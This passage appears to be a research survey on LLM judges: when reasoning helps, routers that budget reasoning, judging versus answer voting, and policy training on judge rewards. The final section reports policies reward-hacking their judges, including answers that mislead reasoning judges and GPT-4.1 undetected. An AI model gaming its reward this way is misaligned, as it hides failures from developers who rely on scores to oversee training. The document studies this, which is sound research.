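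The results also allow a rough comparison between reasoning and size. The 1.7B judge with reasoning was 3.6 points less accurate than the 4B judge without it. It also used about eight times as much compute on writing, if the non-reasoning judges write explanations of similar length. Replacing a very small judge with a larger one should therefore apparently come before adding reasoning. For the 4B judge, reasoning helped more than size, adding 4.5 points, while doubling the model to 8B without reasoning added only 0.2. The 4B judge with reasoning used about three times as much compute on writing as the 8B judge without it.

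Token ratios overstate the extra compute, because the judge has to read the same prompt and answers with or without reasoning. Suppose it reads 1,500 tokens, then writes 200 without reasoning or 1,250 with it. It writes 6.25 times as much with reasoning, but the total rises only from 1,700 to 2,750 tokens, which by the rule of thumb is 1.6 times the compute. This may be why *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a similar study of Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, reports that reasoning multiplied the number of operations by only 1.3 to 2.9.

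### Which judgments improve

Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains from reasoning, and the most gain per extra token, in math and coding. Reasoning helped little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy. The separately trained 7B judges in *Reward Reasoning Model* showed the same pattern.

A benchmark's average therefore depends heavily on its mix of tasks, and the same judge could appear to gain a lot from reasoning on one benchmark and very little on another. Math and coding make up 48% of RewardBench as Zhang and colleagues divide it, but only 26% of JudgeBench, where half the pairs are knowledge questions. RewardBench 2 is about 10% math and has no separate coding category.

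The number of extra tokens reasoning uses also varies with the task. The 4B model used 3.4 times as many tokens with reasoning as without it on WildGuardMix, a set of safety pairs, and 11.2 times as many on Magpie Ultra, a set of general instructions. Because the model already writes less on safety questions, leaving reasoning on for them wastes fewer tokens than the overall ratio suggests.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* partly agrees. At all three sizes, reasoning gave the best accuracy on RewardBench's three non-safety categories (chat, hard chat, and math and code). But the gap was largest on hard chat, where many pairs set a polished answer that misses the instruction against a plainer one that follows it. The judge has to check these answers carefully, even though no calculation is involved. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) also found that reasoning usually helped on legal tasks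 in Chinese, which require a judge to apply knowledge to a case. Whether a verdict takes several steps to reach seems to matter more than the subject.

Zhang and colleagues' case studies support this reading. In one JudgeBench math problem, the judge had to check how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor. Without reasoning, the judge chose an answer for its more detailed explanation, although that answer undercounted the factors of 7 in 49. With reasoning on, the judge worked out 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the other answer.

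When the verdict is obvious, reasoning uses more compute without changing the verdict. In one comparison, one answer attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge chose the iron oxide answer both with and without reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also describe cases in which the reasoning judge widens the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. In their example, a multiple-choice medical question, the reasoning judge debated tuning-fork frequencies and the patient's dominant arm, settled on the wrong option and preferred the answer that supported it. This mistake looks at least as much like missing medical knowledge as like excessive scope. The non-reasoning judge reached the right verdict, but for the weak reason that the answer it preferred had committed to a single option. The three cases illustrating these patterns were hand-picked, so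 they don't show how common the patterns are.

### A router that decides when to pay

If reasoning helps on only some pairs, a developer can save compute by turning it on selectively. Zhang and colleagues first tried asking the judge, in its non-reasoning mode, whether a pair required reasoning. It answered yes more than 99% of the time at every model size, so this saved almost no compute.

They then trained a separate router, a small neural network that reads a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers and picks a mode. For each training pair, they ran the judge in both modes and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router learns to

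maximise average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ C

where a non-reasoning judgment has a cost of 1. If reasoning costs 6.25, a budget of C = 2 pays for reasoning on 19% of pairs, and C = 4 pays for it on 57%.

To enforce the budget, training puts a price λ on each unit of cost. Ignoring the adjustments for robustness and randomness, the router should turn on reasoning when

increase in the chance of a correct verdict > λ × extra cost

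Suppose λ is 0.03 and reasoning uses 5.25 extra units of compute, so the penalty for reasoning is about 0.16. On the train question, reasoning might raise the judge's chance of being right from 0.60 to 0.95, a gain of 0.35, which exceeds the penalty. On the Mars question, the gain might be only 0.01, too small to justify reasoning. If the router uses too much compute during training, λ goes up and the router becomes more selective about when to use reasoning.

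A router can fail when it meets pairs unlike its training data, either by choosing the wrong mode or by overspending. The full method, which Zhang and colleagues call RACER, prepares for this by optimising for a worst case. It considers every reweighting of the training pairs within a fixed KL divergence of the original mix, and looks for a router that does well under the least favourable one. In practice, training gives pair i a weight proportional to

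exp((r̄ − r_i) / τ) for accuracy, and exp((c_i − c̄) / τ) for cost

Here r_i is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, c_i is the cost, and r̄ and c̄ are the averages. A pair the judge got wrong counts 2.7 times as much as one it got right when τ = 1, and 7.4 times as much when τ = 0.5.

This protects against a new mix of familiar pairs but not against new kinds of pair, because the reweighting can't add anything the training data lacks. Pairs written by a much stronger policy could easily fall outside that data.

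The two kinds of weighting can also conflict. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained routers on Magpie Ultra or WildGuardMix, then ran them on OffsetBias, where reasoning costs 4.7 times as much as not reasoning. For the routers trained on Magpie Ultra, this was a shift to cheaper pairs, and the accuracy weighting gave the best results. For those trained on WildGuardMix, it was a shift to more expensive pairs, and the cost weighting kept spending within the budget but lowered accuracy. A developer therefore has to guess in advance which way costs will shift. Zhang and colleagues turned the cost weighting off in their main benchmark tests.

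On held-out pairs similar to its training data, RACER matched or beat a judge that always reasons, while using about half the compute. On the three benchmarks, it also beat choosing at random when to reason. The clearest figures on accuracy per token come from a different pair of judges, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Use of reasoning | Cost | Accuracy | Points gained per extra unit of cost |
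|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 67.3% | – |
| Router | 2.05 | 79.4% | 11.5 |
| Router | 2.45 | 80.4% | 2.6 |
| Router | 2.89 | 80.9% | 1.0 |
| Router | 3.20 | 80.8% | −0.1 |
| Always | 4.12 | 79.9% | −1.0 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first doubling of compute. Turning on reasoning for random pairs, with about as much compute as in the router's second row, gave only 73.0%, so most of the improvement comes from choosing the right pairs. The router could beat constant reasoning because the reasoning judge gets some pairs wrong that the non-reasoning judge gets right. But the two judges are separately trained models, so the router may also be benefiting from differences unrelated to reasoning.

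RACER's lead over other routers is modest. With a budget of 4, it scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than the best of three earlier methods, averaged over the benchmarks, but it often used more of the budget. With the 4B judge, for example, a simple nearest-neighbour router scored 84.1% using 2.5 of the budget, and RACER scored 85.8% using 3.4. The budget covers only the tokens that the judge writes, and leaves out the 4-billion-parameter embedding model that has to read every prompt and both answers before the router can decide.

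### Reasoning only when quick answers disagree

A router can also use the model's own uncertainty, which doesn't require labelled examples of when reasoning helps. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes E-GRM, which first generates five quick outputs in parallel. If at least four agree, it returns their answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of thought, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

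On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model skipped the chain of thought on 58% of items. Xue and colleagues report that this cut waiting time by 62% and operations by 49% compared with reasoning on every item, with no loss of accuracy. However, the model was solving problems, not comparing answers, and agreement means much less when there are only two possible verdicts. Five random guesses at a math answer will rarely match, but five coin flips between A and B produce at least four matching verdicts 37.5% of the time, so a judge that can't tell which answer is better would often skip reasoning.

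Systematic errors are a bigger problem, as they are for voting. If a judge picks the wrong answer 90% of the time on some pair, there is a 92% chance that at least four of its five verdicts will be wrong, and E-GRM will then return the wrong verdict without reasoning. RACER learns from labels, so it can in principle identify pairs on which the quick judge is confidently wrong.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* applies the same idea to two judges. A fast scalar reward model scores most pairs, and a reasoning judge handles the pairs the scalar model is uncertain about. This was more accurate than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the reasoning judge, but it too depends on the scalar model being uncertain when it is wrong.

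### More criteria or a deeper check

Routers turn reasoning on or off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Length Scaling* that the kind of reasoning also matters. A judge can consider more criteria, which they call breadth, or check one judgment more thoroughly, which they call depth.

They built breadth and depth training examples by splitting ordinary critiques into units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a verdict. For a breadth example, they sampled several critiques of the same pair, merged their units and dropped duplicates and rare criteria. For a depth example, a model first solved the task, then used its solution to rewrite its assessments on up to three criteria.

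The Mix-GRM paper compares four versions of a judge trained from Qwen3-8B-Base. One learned from ordinary critiques, one from breadth examples only and one from depth examples only. The fourth, Mix-GRM, learned breadth on preference tasks, such as chat, and depth on correctness tasks, such as math and code. Each version learned to imitate 9,000 examples, then was trained by reinforcement learning on 21,000 more, with a reward only for the right verdict. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE.

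| Style of reasoning | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critique | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth only | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth only | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After imitation, each style helped slightly on its own kind of task and hurt on the other. Breadth gained 1.1 points on preference tasks but lost 2.0 on correctness tasks, while depth gained 0.6 on correctness and lost 2.3 on preference.

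Two cases illustrate the mismatch. A user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and received one detailed answer in English and another in Japanese. The breadth judge counted language among its criteria and chose the Japanese answer, while the depth judge focused on the historical content and chose the English one. In a chemistry question, a wrong answer had magnesium displacing potassium, a more reactive metal. The breadth judge rewarded it for covering more options, while the depth judge solved the problem and rejected it.

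After reinforcement learning, breadth was 4.9 points worse than ordinary critiques on correctness, but depth no longer lowered accuracy on preference and did as well there as breadth. The paper's general claim that a mismatch lowers accuracy therefore holds in both directions only after imitation. A developer who had to choose one of the two styles would do better with depth after full training.

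Mixing the styles worked best on both kinds of task, beating ordinary critiques by 3.7 points on preference and 2.3 points on correctness. The judge also learned to choose between the styles. It used the intended one on 73% of test items after imitation and 95% after reinforcement learning, although style was not part of the reward.

Length doesn't explain the differences between the breadth and depth judges. The breadth judge wrote the most, averaging 824 tokens per judgment against 702 for depth and 731 for the mix, but was the least accurate on correctness. *Beyond Length Scaling* doesn't report the length of the ordinary critiques, so Mix-GRM's lead over them could still come partly from writing more.

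The gains also carried over unevenly to practical use. Mix-GRM averaged 79.4% across the benchmarks, 3.5 points more than FARE-8B, an earlier generative judge. When the two judges picked the best of ten solutions to MATH problems, Mix-GRM reached 43.2% and FARE-8B 35.2%. But when they chose preference pairs for DPO training, the resulting policies performed almost equally well. The policy trained with Mix-GRM averaged a 12.1% win rate on instruction following and 46.4% accuracy on math, compared with 12.0% and 45.8% for the one trained with FARE-8B.

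### How far the small-model results extend

These experiments provide good support for longer reasoning when a judge can solve the task or check an answer step by step, most clearly in math and code and probably also for instructions with a hidden catch. They provide little support for it when the verdict is obvious or the judge lacks a fact it needs. The matched tests on safety give no consistent reason to use it.

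Most of this evidence comes from Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. These models share a developer and much of their training, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement across unrelated models would be. The size of the gains is especially unlikely to carry over to other models. A frontier judge may catch the missing factor of 7 after writing only a short explanation, and long reasoning would then add nothing on that pair.

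But a larger judge will usually have to grade stronger policies, whose mistakes are harder to find, so reasoning could remain just as useful. The matched tests can't settle this because they make the judge larger but keep the answers the same. Reasoning effort needs separate tests in frontier judges and in judges that supply the reward for training. A developer setting a budget for a large judge should run it with and without reasoning on recent answers from the policy it will grade, rather than rely on the ratios measured at 4B or 8B.

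## Answer-selection experiments: judging more or generating more under a fixed budget

Reasoning or voting can make a judge more accurate and still not be worth the compute, because the same compute could generate more answers from the policy. For questions with a short final answer, answer voting can choose among those answers without a judge. This method, which most papers call self-consistency, samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. It needs no compute beyond generating the solutions, so it is the natural baseline for a judge.

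### Two ways to spend 64 solutions' worth of compute

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put both options on one scale. If the same model writes the solutions and judges them, S solutions with V judgments each cost

C = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a judgment relative to a solution, and one unit is the compute for one solution. With λ = 1, a budget of 64 buys 64 solutions and no judgments, or 16 solutions with three judgments each.

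Suppose the policy answers the train question correctly (16:15) 30% of the time and says 16:05 40% of the time, with its remaining answers scattered. With 64 solutions, 16:15 wins the vote only about 17% of the time, and drawing more solutions lowers this further. Now suppose a judge gives three independent yes-or-no verdicts on each of 16 solutions, and each verdict is right 80% of the time. Picking a solution with the most "yes" verdicts gives the right answer about 94% of the time. But if the judge makes the same mistake about 95 minutes as the policy and accepts 16:05 every time, this drops to about 28%.

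The judge helps less on other questions. If the policy is right 60% of the time, a vote among 64 solutions almost always picks the right answer anyway. If it is right 2% of the time, 16 solutions include a right one only 28% of the time, compared with 73% for 64 solutions, and the judge can't pick a right answer that the policy didn't generate. Judging therefore helps mainly on questions where the right answer is among the solutions but the vote picks a wrong one.

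### How much compute a judge needs to beat voting

In their main experiment, Singhi and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write up to 256 solutions to each of 128 competition problems from MATH. The judge was the same model after training on GPT-4o's written checks. It judged each solution up to 32 times, and they selected the solution with the highest average probability of "yes".

With 32 judgments per solution, the judge matched answer voting using a quarter as many solutions. But each judgment counted as two solutions' worth of compute, so generating and judging a solution took 65 times as much compute as generating it alone. At equal compute, voting did better on small budgets and the judge did better on large ones. The table shows how much compute the judge needed relative to voting.

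| Generator and judge | Test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best result | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained judge | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained judge | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
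| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | GPQA-Diamond | Not given | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

The judge eventually does better than voting because voting stops improving, at around 128 solutions in the main experiment. Most of the gains are tiny. A gain of 1.7% on 128 problems is about two problems, and a gain of 2.5% on the 30 problems in AIME, a harder competition, is less than one. Voting was better at low budgets in all six tests, which is more convincing than the size of any single gain.

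The judge helped more on the hardest MATH problems than it did on average, improving on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. The prompted 8B judge needed up to 16 times as much compute as the trained one to reach the same accuracy. Better judges should therefore lower the compute budget at which judging starts to outperform voting, and the 70B and QwQ results are at least consistent with that.

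The cost formula leaves out the tokens that a judge reads, which can matter a lot. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a verifier that checks the steps of solutions by Qwen3-14B and may decline to give an answer. Per problem, the verifier writes about as many tokens as eight solutions, but the total is equivalent to 19 solutions when the tokens it reads are included. The answers it accepted were right 87.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% for answers on which eight sampled solutions all agreed. Each method answered only about 35 of 100 problems, so the difference is fewer than two correct answers. Comparing the verifier with eight solutions rather than 19 also favours it, because that count omits the tokens it reads.

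A scalar judge uses so little compute that running it barely reduces the number of solutions that can be generated under a fixed budget. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and combined its scores with answer voting by adding up the scores of all the solutions that reached each final answer. If 26 solutions reach 16:05 and score 0.2 each, and 19 reach 16:15 and score 0.6 each, then 16:15 wins by 11.4 to 5.2.

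In a test on AIME 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B generated the solutions. A single solution was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 solutions per problem, plain voting reached 66.6%, picking the solution the judge scored highest reached 60.8%, and weighting the votes by the judge's scores reached 68.8%. The judge therefore improved the vote, even though it did worse than plain voting when it chose alone, and it added only 2% to the compute.

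Judging every solution once with Heimdall, a 32B judge that writes long chains of thought, took over 50% more compute than generating them all. Combining votes with scalar scores stayed ahead of Heimdall up to about 2.2 × 10^16 operations per problem, or roughly 35 solutions' worth. Above that, Heimdall did better if it judged each solution twice. This agrees with Singhi and colleagues' results, including their QwQ-32B result on the same competition, although the competition's 30 problems are again a small sample.

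### Checking each step separately

A judge can use its compute to assess the individual steps of a solution instead of judging the whole solution many times. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reasoning models that have no special training as judges. Another model first splits the solution into steps, about ten on average. For each step, the judge reads the problem and the solution up to that point, writes a chain of thought, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The step's score is the probability of 1 relative to 0. The judge then assesses the whole solution in the same way, and the final score is the average of the whole-solution score and the combined step scores.

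Kim and colleagues first tested the step checks on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 math solutions in which the judge has to find the first wrong step, if there is one. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed errors and false alarms.

| Judge | One chain of thought | Eight chains, majority vote | One chain per step | Voting on every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
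| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so checking every step takes about as many chains of thought as voting eight times. Checking every step worked better for all three judges, probably because each chain has to look at a different part of the solution. Kim and colleagues conclude that judging improves steadily with the number of tokens. This holds for the averages, but on GSM8K, the easiest of the four problem sources, the 32B DeepSeek judge's score fell from 83.9 with one chain to 80.3 with one per step.

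For the smallest judge, size mattered more than voting. Even with voting on every step, the 7B model scored lower than the 32B model did with a single chain. For comparison, a 72B scalar model trained to score steps reached 78.3.

The next experiment tested whether this extra judging works better than generating more answers. Three generators answered 4,680 questions in total from seven benchmarks of math, code and science. Scalar judges chose among up to 64 answers per question, while the reasoning judges, which take more compute to run, chose among up to eight.

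| Judge | 1 answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, whole answer, 27B | 38.2% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Scalar, step by step, 72B | 38.2% | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Reasoning, whole answer, 32B | 38.2% | 51.1% | – |
| Reasoning, steps and whole answer, 32B | 38.2% | 52.0% | – |

The paper's introduction reports a lead of 4.3 to 6.6% for reasoning judges, but in the full results the best one leads the 72B scalar judge by only 1.4 points. The 96% confidence interval for best-of-8 with a 32B reasoning judge is about eight points wide. The abstract's more modest claim, that judging more can be as effective as generating more, fits the data better. Checking steps also added less than a point to judging the whole answer, despite requiring about ten more chains of thought per answer.

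These results are compatible with those of Singhi and colleagues because the baselines differ. Kim and colleagues compare reasoning judges with scalar judges and don't report answer voting. In Montgomery and colleagues' test, picking the answer with the top scalar score was almost six points worse than voting, so a reasoning judge could do better than that and still do worse than voting. But voting requires final answers that a program can match, which rules out most code and open-ended writing. Reasoning judges had an especially clear lead on code, so they may be most worth the compute there.

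A small test with a stronger generator also favours reasoning judges. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 50.0% of AIME 2024 problems correctly with one attempt and 66.7% when it judged eight of its own solutions. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, its accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.2%. When a 7B scalar judge that scores steps chose among 64 of the same model's solutions, accuracy fell below the single-attempt level, to 40.0% on AIME and 73.5% on AMC. The scalar judge could raise the accuracy of weaker generators, so its training apparently didn't carry over to this model.

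### Reranking, search and revision

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained specifically for judging. Their benchmark, JETTS, uses eight generators of 6.7 to 72 billion parameters and covers math, code and instruction following. Its simplest task is reranking, in which a judge chooses among ten answers. One of the ten is the generator's greedy answer, and the other nine are random samples. The score is

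h = (judge's result − greedy result) / (perfect selection − greedy result)

If the greedy answers are right 60% of the time, perfect selection would be right 80% of the time, and the judge's selections are right 63% of the time, h is 0.15. A negative score means the developer should have kept the greedy answer. The second task, beam search, uses the same formula. The third task is revision, and its score is explained below.

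| Judge | Reranking | Beam search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Best scalar judge of whole answers | 0.113 | – | – |
| Scalar judge of steps, 7B | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

In reranking, the best 70B judges beat the scalar outcome reward models, while the 8B judges were barely better than the greedy answer. But the language-model judges compared answers in pairs, and ten answers make 45 pairs. If a 70B judge writes as much per comparison as an 8B generator writes per answer, those comparisons use about as much compute as generating 390 more answers. On the two math sets where Zhou and colleagues could measure answer voting, no judge reliably beat it. Only the largest judges improved results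 substantially, and only for the weaker generators.

JETTS also gives some direct evidence on how well judges work with larger generators. On math, judges with about a tenth as many parameters as the generator did worse than the greedy answer on average, and results improved as the judge grew relative to the generator. On instruction following, even relatively small judges helped. On code, judges made results worse on average at every size ratio. A larger judge is therefore most clearly useful on math, but answer voting also works well there and takes much less compute.

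In beam search, the judge chooses among partial solutions while the generator is still writing them. The generator proposes ten versions of the next line, the judge keeps five, and the generator continues each in two ways. A 7B process reward model, which gives each step a numerical score, beat every generative judge at this task. This may be because the generative judges were trained on finished answers, but giving them a completed version of each partial solution improved the results of some and worsened those of others.

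Unlike scalar judges, generative judges can also write critiques for the generator to use. In the revision task, the generator revises one answer up to nine times in response to the judge's critiques, and the judge picks the best version. Zhou and colleagues divide the result by the result for greedy answers and by the result for reranking ten separate samples, then keep the lower ratio. No judge scored above 1, which would have meant that revision beat both.

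The critiques often focused on clarity or style rather than correctness. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found that judges gave high scores to wrong answers because the answers were easy to follow. Judges also criticized minor style issues in correct answers, and the generator sometimes then changed a right answer to a wrong one. These judges predate most of the reasoning judges of 2025, which may write better critiques. But *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for models that critique themselves. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two well-known revision methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, performed worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

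### Why the highest-rated errors matter most

The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic are only four points apart on RewardBench, but in JETTS reranking they scored 0.039 and 0.177. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its pairs come from different generators, so a judge can often spot the better answer by its style. Answers that all come from one generator offer fewer such clues.

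Pairwise accuracy also doesn't determine how well a judge selects from many answers, because selection depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time, and a judge ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 95% of pairs. If all the errors come from 5% of wrong answers, which the judge scores above every right answer, it picks a right answer 71% of the time when choosing among eight. With 64 answers, this falls to 10%, because the pool nearly always contains one of the overrated answers. If the errors are instead spread out, so that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves, a judge with the same 95% accuracy would pick a right answer from the 64 nearly every time.

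Real judges can behave like the first one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an 8B scalar judge of steps raised accuracy from 38.2% with one answer to 40.2% with two, but with 64 answers accuracy fell to 35.5%, lower than with a single answer and no judge. With the best scalar judge, accuracy was still rising at 64 answers, so the finite best number of answers from the theory has to be measured for each judge.

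Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a simple formula for judges that accept or reject each answer. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, τ the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system returns a random accepted answer, then on a given question

chance of success = (τp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = τp + f(1 − p)

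As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success levels off at τp/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, this limit is 79% on questions where p is 0.3, but only 32% where p is 0.05. Generating more answers can't raise this limit, so on hard questions the remaining budget has to go into reducing false acceptances.

Taking a majority vote over more judgments raises the ceiling only if it increases the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar found that using more judges lowered the ceiling there, but not on GPQA's science questions.

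### Dividing the budget

Once a developer has decided to use a judge, the budget still has to be split between solutions and judgments. Singhi and colleagues varied both for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, found the best split at each budget, and fitted a rule:

best number of solutions ∝ C^0.57, best number of judgments per solution ∝ C^0.39

Under this rule, a developer with ten times the budget should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. In all three cases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of judgments per solution, but the exponents differ enough that one model's rule may not suit another. The exponents also describe only how to scale the two numbers, so a developer still has to find a good starting split.

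Results also depend on how the judge uses its share of the budget. *V1* (2026) has a model compare pairs of its own solutions, choosing pairs to make each comparison as informative as possible. With 16 solutions, this beat scoring them one at a time at the same total budget, without comparing all 120 possible pairs.

Iyengar tested several fixed rules for splitting a budget between generating and judging, including an adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' exponents, on public data from 26 models and 175 software agents. Each rule fell at least 2.5 points short of the best split in hindsight in at least one setting. Iyengar's alternative, SPLIT, starts with a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 answers per task. It uses the pilot to estimate how often the generator is right and how the judge errs, then searches for the split with the highest predicted success. SPLIT came within 0.8 points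 of the best split on new tasks, but the pilot requires reliable labels.

The developer may need to repeat the pilot when the generator improves. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable generators were more likely to pass verification, which confirmed an earlier result. For verifiers that output a score, Iyengar attributes this to the acceptance threshold, so recalibrating the threshold may fix the problem without replacing the verifier.

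## Training a policy on reasoning judges with reinforcement learning

A judge that is good at choosing among finished answers can still fail as a source of reward, because training moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale published an experiment in which they trained policies using rewards from direct and reasoning judges of several sizes.

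### One reference judge and its students

The experiment uses the reference-judge design of Gao and colleagues. The reference judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It reads a prompt with one answer and scores the answer as a whole number from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores.

The direct judges had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and learned by imitation to output only the reference's score. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the chains of thought that the reference wrote before its scores, and then trained with GRPO on a reward based on those scores.

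Each judge then supplied the reward for policies that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The policies trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. As training progressed, the training judge and the reference both scored the policy's answers to a separate set of test prompts. Serving the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policy.

Static accuracy here means agreement with the reference, measured by Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. The 14B direct judge scored 41.73 before training and 87.82 after training, when it disagreed with the reference about 12% as much as chance would produce.

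### Direct judges of every size failed

Most policies trained on a direct judge eventually got the maximum score of 9 from that judge, while their scores from the reference rose at first and then collapsed. This hacking occurred with judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but larger judges delayed the collapse and generally let the policy reach a higher peak. A developer who checks the policy against the reference and stops training at the peak would therefore benefit from a larger judge.

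Using a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point didn't prevent reward hacking either. The researchers tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14B judge and the Llama policy, and the hacking was similar in every run.

### Reasoning judges and the headline result

Policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly the maximum score from those judges, but this time the reference's score kept rising too. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that. The 1.7B reasoning judge did less well, so size mattered for reasoning judges too. Policies trained on it hacked less severely than those trained on the 1.7B direct judge, and the reference's score peaked higher, but it still declined as training went on.

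The researchers read the answers and found that the high reference scores came from answers that misled the judges, including GPT-4.1, which grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The result is therefore less encouraging for developers of reasoning judges than it first appears.

It helps to split each score into parts:

reference's score = real quality + reference's own error

training judge's score = reference's score + copying error

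A direct judge apparently differs from the reference judge it copies in many ways that a policy can exploit. Exploiting these differences raises the training judge's score but not the reference's, so the hacking is visible. A reasoning judge that copies the reference closely leaves fewer such differences. The policy then has to write better answers or exploit the reference's own errors, and either one raises the reference's score.

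The headline result therefore shows only that reasoning judges kept agreeing with the reference while a policy trained against them, and that direct judges didn't. It doesn't show whether the policies became more useful. Some of the slow early rise may be real improvement, but the reference's score can't show how much.

The reasoning judges' failure was worse in one respect, because the scores did not reveal it. A developer using a direct judge could see the reference score falling and know to stop. A developer who used a reasoning judge and looked only at the scores would have kept training, and would probably have chosen the final version of the policy as the best.

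A second judge helps detect reward hacking only if it makes different mistakes from the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's score and that of a stronger judge from another model family, with the caveat that the stronger judge is not ground truth. By that measure, the policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges would appear to show little reward hacking, because the training and evaluation judges both gave them high scores.

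The Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. Arena-Hard should have been a fairly independent check, since it uses different prompts and a different judge and compares answers in pairs. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share some weaknesses, so a judge from another developer might have done better. The reference judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers revised its instructions several times. The policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't score as high on Arena-Hard.

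### What the judge has to learn from the reference

The researchers then tested whether reasoning judges tracked the reference so much better because any chain of thought helps. They trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without training them on the reference's reasoning. Policies trained on these judges hacked the reward in much the same way as those trained on direct judges.

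Another possibility is that the direct judges lacked guidance about what to look for. The researchers had the reference write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14B direct judge, both during its training and when it scored the policy. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement but didn't prevent hacking.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
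| Reasoning 8B, both stages | 89.34 | Reference score keeps rising |
| Direct 14B | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning 4B, both stages | 85.94 | Reference score keeps rising |
| Reasoning 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |

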